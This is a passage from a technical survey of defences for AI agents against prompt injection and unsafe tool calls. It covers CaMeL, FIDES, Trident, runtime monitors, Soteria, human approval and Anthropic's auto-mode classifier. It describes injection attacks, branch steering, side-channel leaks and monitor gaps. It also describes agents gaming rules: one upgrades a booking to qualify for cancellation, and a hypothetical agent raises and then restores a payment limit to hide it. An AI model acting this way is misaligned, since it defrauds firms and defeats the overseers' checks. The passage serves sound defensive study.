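| Dual model | The model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Tasks in which the text contains the instructions to carry out |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee |
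| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the exact wording of the request |

The last pattern protects against a malicious user, or a user who pastes in an attacker's text. The other five protect mainly against third parties. For example, suppose an assistant must find this month's invoices among the firm's files and email them to the accountant. With map-reduce, a separate, isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who writes one of the files can trick the model into a false "yes" and get that file sent to the accountant, but cannot make the assistant send any other file.

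Fixing the plan gives only partial protection, because untrusted text can still affect the inputs to each call. If the user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite that email, though it cannot add a second one. Calls that look harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent whose plan only includes finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

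### CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed that a privileged model should plan and call tools while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. The quarantined model's output goes into a named variable, and the privileged model can use the name without seeing the contents. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, develops this dual-model pattern into a full system.

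The CaMeL paper identifies a flaw in this design. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the address stored in the variable, without having read the injection.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the remedy. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records, which CaMeL calls capabilities, against a policy. For "pay this month's invoices", a simple program might be:

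```
for mail in search_email("invoice", month="this month"):
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", mail)
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

When the loop reaches the stranger's invoice for €780, the quarantined model correctly extracts the stranger's account number. The interpreter then checks both of the payment's inputs against the firm's policy.

| Input | Origin on its label | Policy | Result |
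|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, €780 | An outsider's email | Any origin, up to €1,000 | Passes |
| Payee's account number | An outsider's email | Only the supplier ledger | Fails |

The interpreter blocks the payment or asks the office manager to approve it. If the invoice also contained white text about forwarding mail, that text would not affect the plan. The privileged model never reads it, and the program has no line that sends mail.

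The firm's earlier policy, which compared the account number with the ledger, would have caught this fraud too, but checking the number's origin also catches a permitted value that comes from an untrusted source. Suppose the stationery supplier, whose account is in the ledger, sends a bill in the cleaning company's name but lists the supplier's own account number. The earlier policy would accept that number because it is in the ledger, while the origin check would catch it because its label shows that it came from an email.

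The check on origin would also make the interpreter block the genuine invoices, because they arrived by email too. A better program goes through the suppliers in the ledger. For each one, it has the quarantined model extract the amount from the supplier's latest invoice, then pays the account listed in the ledger. CaMeL therefore depends on the privileged model to write a program that both completes the task and satisfies the policy.

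### The guarantee and its limits

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only the tool calls that a plan permits, and that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine the plan. Second, the interpreter enforces the chosen policy on every tool call. Untrusted data may select a branch that is already in the program, but it cannot add one.

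The guarantee does not ensure that the data are true. If the stranger's false invoice is the latest one in the cleaning company's name, the better program pays the real cleaning company €780 instead of €610. The firm overpays by €170, though the stranger gains nothing.

An attacker can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan, an attack called branch steering. The danger is greatest for agents that operate a screen, because a fake button can lead the program down a harmful path that its plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and identifies this weakness. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 74 attack configurations. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted CaMeL and 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so fixing the plan in advance hardly helped. The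 paper's design, COBRA, also fixes which inputs and destinations each branch may use. It reduced attack success to zero on the paper's benchmark and kept 97% of benign utility.

CaMeL trusts the user, so it does not block harmful requests from the user. A trainee who asks for everyone's salaries gets a program that fetches them, unless a policy forbids it. CaMeL also trusts the tools, so a poisoned tool description could still mislead the privileged model.

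These designs can also leak secrets through side channels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows two such leaks. In the first, labels miss a secret because a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the flag as secret, even though the flag now reveals that the balance is high. The second leak is in the ordinary Python loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. These leaks are harder to exploit than a normal injection because an outsider cannot write the program.

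Somebody also has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden, and the risk that users asked for approval too often will agree to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about policies.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as data, but the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their extension,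 multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and stopped every attack in their tests.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections, to measure how much these designs reduce task completion. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports that without attacks, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of the tasks undefended and 42.3% with CaMeL. It also reports that no attack on CaMeL succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also introduces a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

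Both tests used CaMeL's released code, but competitors have little reason to tune it well, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt it. In *Trident*'s test, any call that the policy refused ended the run, though a real user might have approved the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at up to 30% in the original evaluations of CaMeL and a similar system.

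CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended system partly because of its policies. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. The rest of the loss comes from fixing the program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. It completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended system on average across five models, but only 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write better programs, though most of the failures still arose because the program could not respond to what it found.

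### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels every piece of data and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies the technique to an agent that chooses each step as it goes.

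Each item in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the item. If $z$ combines $x$ and $y$, then

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

Suppose the office manager and the owner may read the ledger, and the office manager and the cleaning company may read an email. Then only the office manager may read a summary of both.

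Two policies use these labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data alone determined it. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Under the second policy, an injection could still trigger a message, but only to recipients allowed to read the data in it.

The labels also apply to the model's context. If the planning model reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted and the first policy blocks any later payment. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does. When the planner needs a fact from a hidden result, it can query a quarantined model that replies in a restricted form. A yes or no to "Does this email request a meeting?" carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it, for example by creating a calendar entry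 if the answer is yes. Costa and colleagues did not test these restricted answers on AgentDojo.

FIDES blocks the direct flow of secret data to an outsider, but an observer might still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a stronger one would block almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

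With policy checks on, none of AgentDojo's attacks truly succeeded against FIDES. Under those checks, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks using GPT-4o, while an ordinary agent completed 37.5%, down from 98.8% without checks. On the travel tasks, also with checks on, the ordinary agent completed 73% and FIDES 41%, because many travel tools did not require a trusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

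### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences, because an undefended agent should not make payments alone and so in practice would ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent could complete without any approval, and by this measure information-flow control made the agent more useful. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their own extension of FIDES, 59.1%.

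Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The risk is that an office manager who endorses an email also endorses any instructions written in white text, which may not be visible on the screen.

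CaMeL has no theorem that covers every program its model might write, so Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes the labels on its inputs to its result. They proved that untrusted inputs cannot change the distribution of trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through exceptions the program states explicitly. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, and the verified interpreter is the harness that runs the agent. Their agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

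*Trident* divides the work among three models. One plans without reading untrusted text, another reads that text but has no permissions, and the third writes the task's policies from the user's request and other trusted information. Ordinary software checks everything they produce. In its main example, which resembles the firm's false invoice, a caterer's email contains a planted line saying that the bank details have changed. The new account number is labeled untrusted, and the policy accepts only an account from the firm's vendor records, so the payment fails.

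Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, *Trident*'s planner can revise its plan after each answer. Every answer must come from a fixed set of options, and the software counts how much information it could carry. Whether the email contains an invoice costs one bit, and which of three approved vendors sent it costs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If the administrator allows $\beta$ bits of answers and $\sigma$ bits of feedback about whether calls succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most

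$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different courses of action, with everything else held constant. Lean has checked this proof as well.

The bound is loose in practice. In a median run on *Trident*'s benchmark, the answers used at least 19 bits and the feedback at least 5. That is at least 24 bits in total, enough to allow nearly 17 million courses of action. Even a single bit can do harm if the policy permits a harmful action. The budgets never took effect in the main tests, so the good results came from hiding the text, applying the policies and asking the user.

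### Agents that must change their plans

Xiang and colleagues object that a fixed plan is too brittle for realistic work. A missing software package can break it even when there is no attacker, and someone debugging a program cannot know in advance which files the agent will need. They argue that agents must revise both plans and policies as they learn more. When a security decision needs a language model's judgement, they would let that model see only narrow, structured information and decide only a narrow question.

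They also argue that benchmarks have hidden the problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy. *AgentDyn* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that most instructions in outside content are harmless and useful, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. An agent that ignores all instructions in outside content will be secure but will often fail at its task.

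*Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, to test this. In 43 of its 45 tasks, the user leaves part of the plan to an email or other outside content that also contains the attacker's text. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column assumes that a careless user approves every request.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed, under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
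|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.6% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| FIDES, without approvals | 38.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 84.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| *Trident* | 79.4% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

These figures support the objection. CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped every attack but failed nearly all the tasks. The designers found that CaMeL completed 116 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In another 574, the policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

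FIDES with approvals completed the most tasks, but its flexibility depended more on the user. It asked for approval 1.46 times per attacked run, compared with 1.18 for *Trident*, and once its planner had read untrusted text, the user's judgement was the only remaining check. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded against either system. *Trident* cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run on this benchmark, compared with at most about $0.05 for the undefended agent.

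*Trident*'s designers wrote ReplanInject to contain the tasks that fixed plans handle worst, so such tasks may be much less common in ordinary work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant would rarely need outsiders' text to determine its sequence of actions, so it would lose little usefulness by following a flexible enough plan. Xiang and colleagues consider general-purpose agents, which do more open-ended work. The two positions are compatible, and a firm can check which applies to it by counting how many of its past requests left the choice of action to an outsider.

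For the office assistant, paying invoices needs little replanning. A program that starts from the ledger can handle the regular suppliers and refer anything else to the office manager. "Deal with the caterer's email" does need replanning, so a design like *Trident* is worth its drawbacks there. However, when the choice of actions depended on the content, *Trident* completed only 22% to 41% of attacked tasks, depending on the model.

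The request "Do whatever this email asks" poses a different problem because it lets the email's author choose the actions. An attacker's instruction then looks just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow, and no policy can always distinguish them. The office manager would do better to read the email first and name the actions to take.

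## Checking each action against rules, and asking a person

CaMeL, FIDES and *Trident* all rely on a final step in which software checks a proposed tool call against a policy, then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. Many simpler agents have no other protection. How well this step works depends on what the rules can express, who wrote them, and how carefully the person answers.

### What a monitor can enforce

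Runtime verification means checking a run against a precise rule while the run is in progress. A runtime monitor in the harness receives each tool call before it takes effect and decides whether the run may continue. Here, a trajectory is a sequence of events $\sigma = e_1 e_2 e_3 \ldots$, where each event is a tool call or its result. A policy is the set $P$ of trajectories that the firm allows.

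Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can achieve if it can only observe a run and halt it. Such a monitor has the past events but no information about future ones. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every forbidden run goes wrong at some definite step, after which no continuation could make the run acceptable:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P,$$

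where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ events and $\tau$ is any continuation. Policies of this form are called safety properties. "Never pay an unapproved account" is a safety property, because the violation happens at one particular payment.

Requirements that something must eventually happen, such as "eventually finish the task", are liveness properties rather than safety properties. An assistant that has paid nothing after forty steps might still pay every invoice at step forty-one, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the run would only ensure that the invoices stay unpaid. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a shop that has taken a customer's money from doing anything else before it delivers, but cannot make it deliver.

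Some safety properties are also impossible to enforce by halting the assistant. "Answer every customer within an hour" fails at a definite moment, but the hour still runs out if the assistant is halted. Information leaks are a different problem, because whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the assistant would have written if the secret had been different. A monitor with only one run to examine cannot make that comparison, so the labels described in the previous section enforce a stricter rule instead.

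The result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. If the office assistant can also pay through the bank's website, a rule about the payment tool does not block payments made there.

### A payment rule with a gap

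The firm's payment policy might look like this in a monitor, with a line added to prevent duplicate payments:

```
paid = empty set

before pay(account, amount, invoice):
    if invoice is in paid:              block
    if account is not in the ledger:    ask a person
    if amount > 1000:                   ask a person
    otherwise:                          allow, and add invoice to paid
```

Suppose the assistant can now also edit the ledger, to keep suppliers' details up to date. The monitor would treat three trajectories as follows.

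| Trajectory | Decision |
|---|---|
| Search the mail, read the ledger, pay the stationer €240, pay the cleaners €610 | Allows both payments |
| Search the mail, pay €780 to the account number on the stranger's invoice | Holds the payment and asks the office manager |
| Search the mail, replace the cleaners' account number in the ledger with the stranger's, pay €780 to that account | Allows the payment |

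In the last case, the stranger gets the money by writing that the cleaners have changed banks. The monitor applies the rule correctly, but the rule's author restricted payments and forgot to restrict the edits that determine which payments are acceptable. Requiring approval for every change of account number would close this gap.

In a test reported in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a real agent found a similar gap. A simulated airline customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the airline's policy allowed customers to cancel business-class bookings. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the cancellation was the expected result. *Soteria*'s own formal eligibility rule requires only that an earlier lookup show a business-class cabin, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by upgrading,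 looking up the reservation again and then cancelling.

### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such rules, so builders don't have to program a new monitor for each agent. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

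The researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky requests in 25 categories. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Another 58 programs, which the rules did not flag, belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw. If those unflagged programs are excluded, the rules flagged 91% of the rest.

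A second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in a single category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run took ten seconds or more. A response that involves a person or a model takes longer than the check. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that the language can express known risks but are weaker evidence about unforeseen ones.

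*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice". When a call is blocked, the harness can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. The conditions refer only to the current call, so a rule could cap a single payment but not the month's total, unless something rewrote the rule after each payment.

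On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agent's ability to complete its tasks. Shi and colleagues give no figures for delay. They excluded attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading a travel-booking agent to choose the attacker's hotel over another legitimate one, and removed two such attacks from the benchmark.

Another limitation of Progent, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), is that it checks only tool calls, so it does not prevent an attack that changes what the agent tells its user. An assistant could still give an office manager a false summary of a contract without breaking any rule.

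### Proofs about plans

A monitor that blocks a call late in a task can leave the task half done. If an agent has cancelled a firm's cleaning contract and the monitor then blocks it from signing the new one, the firm has no cleaners. Checking the whole plan first could prevent this.

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, does so in four steps:

1. A language model drafts formal rules from the organisation's written policy and the tools' documentation, and people correct them. This happens once for each kind of work.
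2. For each request, the model writes a plan as a set of states connected by tool calls, with explicit conditions at every branch.
3. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a proof fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests.
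4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor checks each call against the same rules.

Dafny examines every path in a plan in advance, so it can check some requirements that a halting monitor cannot enforce. For example, one rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't determine during the write whether the agent will later read the file, but Dafny can verify that every successful path in the plan includes the read.

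Dafny does not prove that the agent will finish the user's task. A plan may end by refusing the request, and the agent may depart from the plan. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as documented, and it works only for plans without loops.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 involving files, documents and a command line. To compare Soteria with AgentSpec, they translated their rules into AgentSpec's format. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

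| Tasks | No monitor: completed | No monitor: completed without breaking a rule | AgentSpec: completed without breaking a rule | Soteria: completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests, but this was close to guaranteed because its monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. The gain in completed work is more informative. On the retail tasks, the unmonitored agent often collected everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human, whereas the plan specified which change to make.

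The paper's conclusion that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" is too strong. On the file and document tasks, the agent completed 30.2% without a monitor and 18.6% with Soteria, so an organisation that cared little about the rules would get less done with Soteria. Soteria's advantage over simpler monitoring also varies. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with a smaller model and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% on average and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

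The proofs did not stop violations by themselves. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, agents broke the rules 13 times when following unverified plans and 10 times when following verified ones. Only adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. Planning also added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each conversation turn, depending on the model, and raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80.

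*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a comparable check to CaMeL. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through those states, to look for violations of rules about the order of events. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it so the agent can repair the plan before changing anything.

Checks of this kind need a finished plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that they cannot cover steps an agent decides on during the run in response to what it finds, and that most realistic agents work this way. Soteria partly avoids this problem by writing a new plan each time the user replies, and otherwise relies on its monitor.

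### Rules written by a language model

Few firms will write formal rules for every request, so all of these systems use a language model to write some of the rules. The word "verified" can then mislead, because a proof relates two formal objects to each other, and it may be that neither matches what the firm wanted.

*VeriGuard* (2025) turns a security request in ordinary language into both a policy function, which will judge the agent's actions, and the formal constraints that the function must satisfy. A verifier then proves that the function satisfies the constraints, but this doesn't prove that the constraints match the request. Suppose the office manager writes "pay only suppliers we know", and the model turns this into a constraint that the payee must be in the firm's address book. The proof would succeed, but the assistant could pay anyone who had ever exchanged email with the firm.

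Progent's proof concerns changes to a policy. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outsider's text has arrived, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a solver checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

for the proposed policy $P'$. If so, the update only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. An injection that fools the model into adding a payment tool therefore cannot take effect silently. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

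| System | What the software proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | The policy function satisfies the formal constraints | The constraints express what the person asked for |
| Progent | No update adds permissions without approval | The first policy fits the task, and the approver refuses harmful additions |
| Soteria | Every path through a fully verified plan obeys the formal rules | The rules match the written policy, and the tools behave as documented |

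These assumptions can fail even when people review the rules. He and colleagues went through each written policy clause by clause, spending a few hours on each set of tasks, and produced 98 formulas. While auditing the test results, they still found rules they had encoded wrongly and others that were missing.

Wang and colleagues measured how well a model could write AgentSpec rules by itself. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, caught 87% of the risky programs. For the household robot, their precision was 96% and their recall was 71%, so few alarms were false but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. In simulated driving, they prevented five of eight violations.

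Some of o1's rules were too broad and others too narrow. When asked to prevent harm from spilled liquids, it banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. When asked to protect critical files, it sometimes protected only those named in its examples. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but "critical" would remain ambiguous until someone at the firm decided which files it covered.

### Human approval

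When a rule cannot settle whether to allow an action, the harness usually asks a person. That person also makes mistakes, approving some fraction of dangerous actions and refusing some fraction of safe ones.

The best evidence on how people use permission checks comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

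Anthropic tested how closely people pay attention to permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is evidence of approval fatigue.

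Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on their own systems may be more careful. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

The person approving a request also needs to understand it. A request to run a script by name does not show what the script does, and in Invariant Labs' experiment with Cursor, the approval dialog left out the stolen login keys. Long logs of raw tool calls are also hard to check, because the one line that matters looks like the others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

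A person could easily approve the office assistant's request to run `pay(account, 780, invoice)` without checking it. The harness could instead display "€780 to an account the firm has never paid; the cleaners' usual account is different". Ordinary software should generate that message from the ledger, because an attacker's text could influence a summary written by the model.

Approval also has to come at the right point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a tool called AgentProof. Of the 18 agent workflows it checked, 55% failed a policy on where a person must approve. Good results with human approval may also depend on an idealised reviewer. Successful attacks against Progent fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every later expansion of it, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address.

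### Classifiers that approve routine calls

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, replaces most of these requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the harness sorts the calls:

- Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set.
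- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

The classifier is a language model instructed to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the call, it judges the same input again, this time writing out its reasoning. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user.

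The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a call, and hostile text in a web page does not reach it. However, the classifier cannot tell where an input came from. If the office manager typed "pay the cleaners" and the assistant proposed a payment of €780, the classifier could not determine whether the account number came from the ledger or from a stranger's email, so the firm would still need its payment rule.

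In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Result after the quick check | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Blocked 8.5% of harmless calls | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

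The second stage thus removes most false alarms but increases the number of missed dangers. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

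By August, the classifier was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with human testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding a tired reviewer would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

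The classifier has little effect on speed, though Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives no figure for the delay. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its evidence supports using the classifier to replace routine approvals that people click through many times a day, but Anthropic did not test how well a careful reviewer handles a single important question.

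### Undoing what got through

Since rules have gaps and reviewers make mistakes, some harmful actions will take effect. The firm can roll some of them back, for example by restoring the ledger from last night's backup. For a payment or an email, a compensating action, such as asking the bank to recall the money or sending a correction, may offset the harm.

A rollback recovers only what someone saved, so Anthropic's classifier receives the current state of the project's version control before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, or the mistake that destroys the data could destroy the backup too. A rollback can also do harm, because restoring last night's ledger erases the correct entries staff made this morning.

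AgentSpec's preset actions could start some repairs automatically, such as locking the ledger after an unexpected deletion. But a repair is also a tool call and needs its own rule. If an assistant is allowed to recall payments without approval, a fraudster could use it to take back money that the firm owes to an honest supplier.

Delaying the irreversible step usually takes less effort. In Soteria's strict mode, the harness first stages a call, which fixes its inputs without running it, and commits it only after approval. The office assistant could likewise prepare the month's payments as drafts, which can be deleted if they contain mistakes. The harness would check each draft and the total, show the office manager one readable list, and only then submit the payments to the bank.

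## Testing whether an agent completes its task reliably and safely

An office assistant that never made any payments would pass every check on forbidden payments. A tester also has to check whether the assistant does its job, by giving it the job many times and examining what it did.

### State and path

Grading only the assistant's closing message can miss failures, because the assistant could write "I have paid the stationer and the cleaners" even if the bank had rejected one of the payments.

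The tester therefore builds a small copy of the firm, with a mailbox, a supplier ledger and a simulated bank in a known starting state. A script or another model plays the office manager and asks for this month's invoices to be paid. When the run ends, a program compares the final state with the state a correct run would leave. The bank should have exactly two new payments, €240 to the stationer and €610 to the cleaners, and nothing else should have changed. Without that last condition, an assistant that paid both bills and then deleted the mailbox would pass the test.

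τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, uses this state-based grading for simulated airline and retail agents. It compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one the task should produce, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

Two runs can leave the same final state even though one broke a rule. Suppose the firm receives a €1,400 repair bill that the office manager would approve if asked, and the assistant's builder has carelessly let the assistant edit the payment settings.

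| Step | Permitted run | Forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes the payment, which the harness holds | Proposes the payment, which the harness holds |
| 2 | Asks the office manager, who approves | Raises the payment limit from €1,000 to €2,000 |
| 3 | Pays €1,400 | Pays €1,400 |
| 4 | Reports the payment | Restores the limit and reports the payment |
| Final state | Bill paid once, limit €1,000 | Bill paid once, limit €1,000 |

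Only the trajectory distinguishes these runs, so the tester also needs trajectory checks, such as "no change to the settings" and "an approval before any payment above €1,000". The airline agent that upgraded a booking in order to cancel it received full credit because its grader lacked such a check. Trajectory checks work best when they forbid particular steps. A check that prescribed the whole sequence would fail an assistant for harmlessly reading the ledger before the mail.

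The log of tool calls is not enough by itself to show that an agent completed its task. A payment call shows that the agent tried to pay, but the bank may have refused the payment.

A single success rate also doesn't show how the other runs failed. An assistant that stops to ask for help and one that pays a stranger both count as failures. The tester should count clean completions, harmless failures and harmful runs separately.

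### Eight successes in a row

Since one good run proves little, researchers use two measures of repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, pass@k is 99.999999% and pass^k is about 43%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that works. The firm cannot pay its invoices eight times and keep the best attempt, so it needs the payments to be right every month. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time will more likely than not make a mistake within eight months.

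To estimate pass^k, τ-bench runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and averages the following fraction over all tasks:

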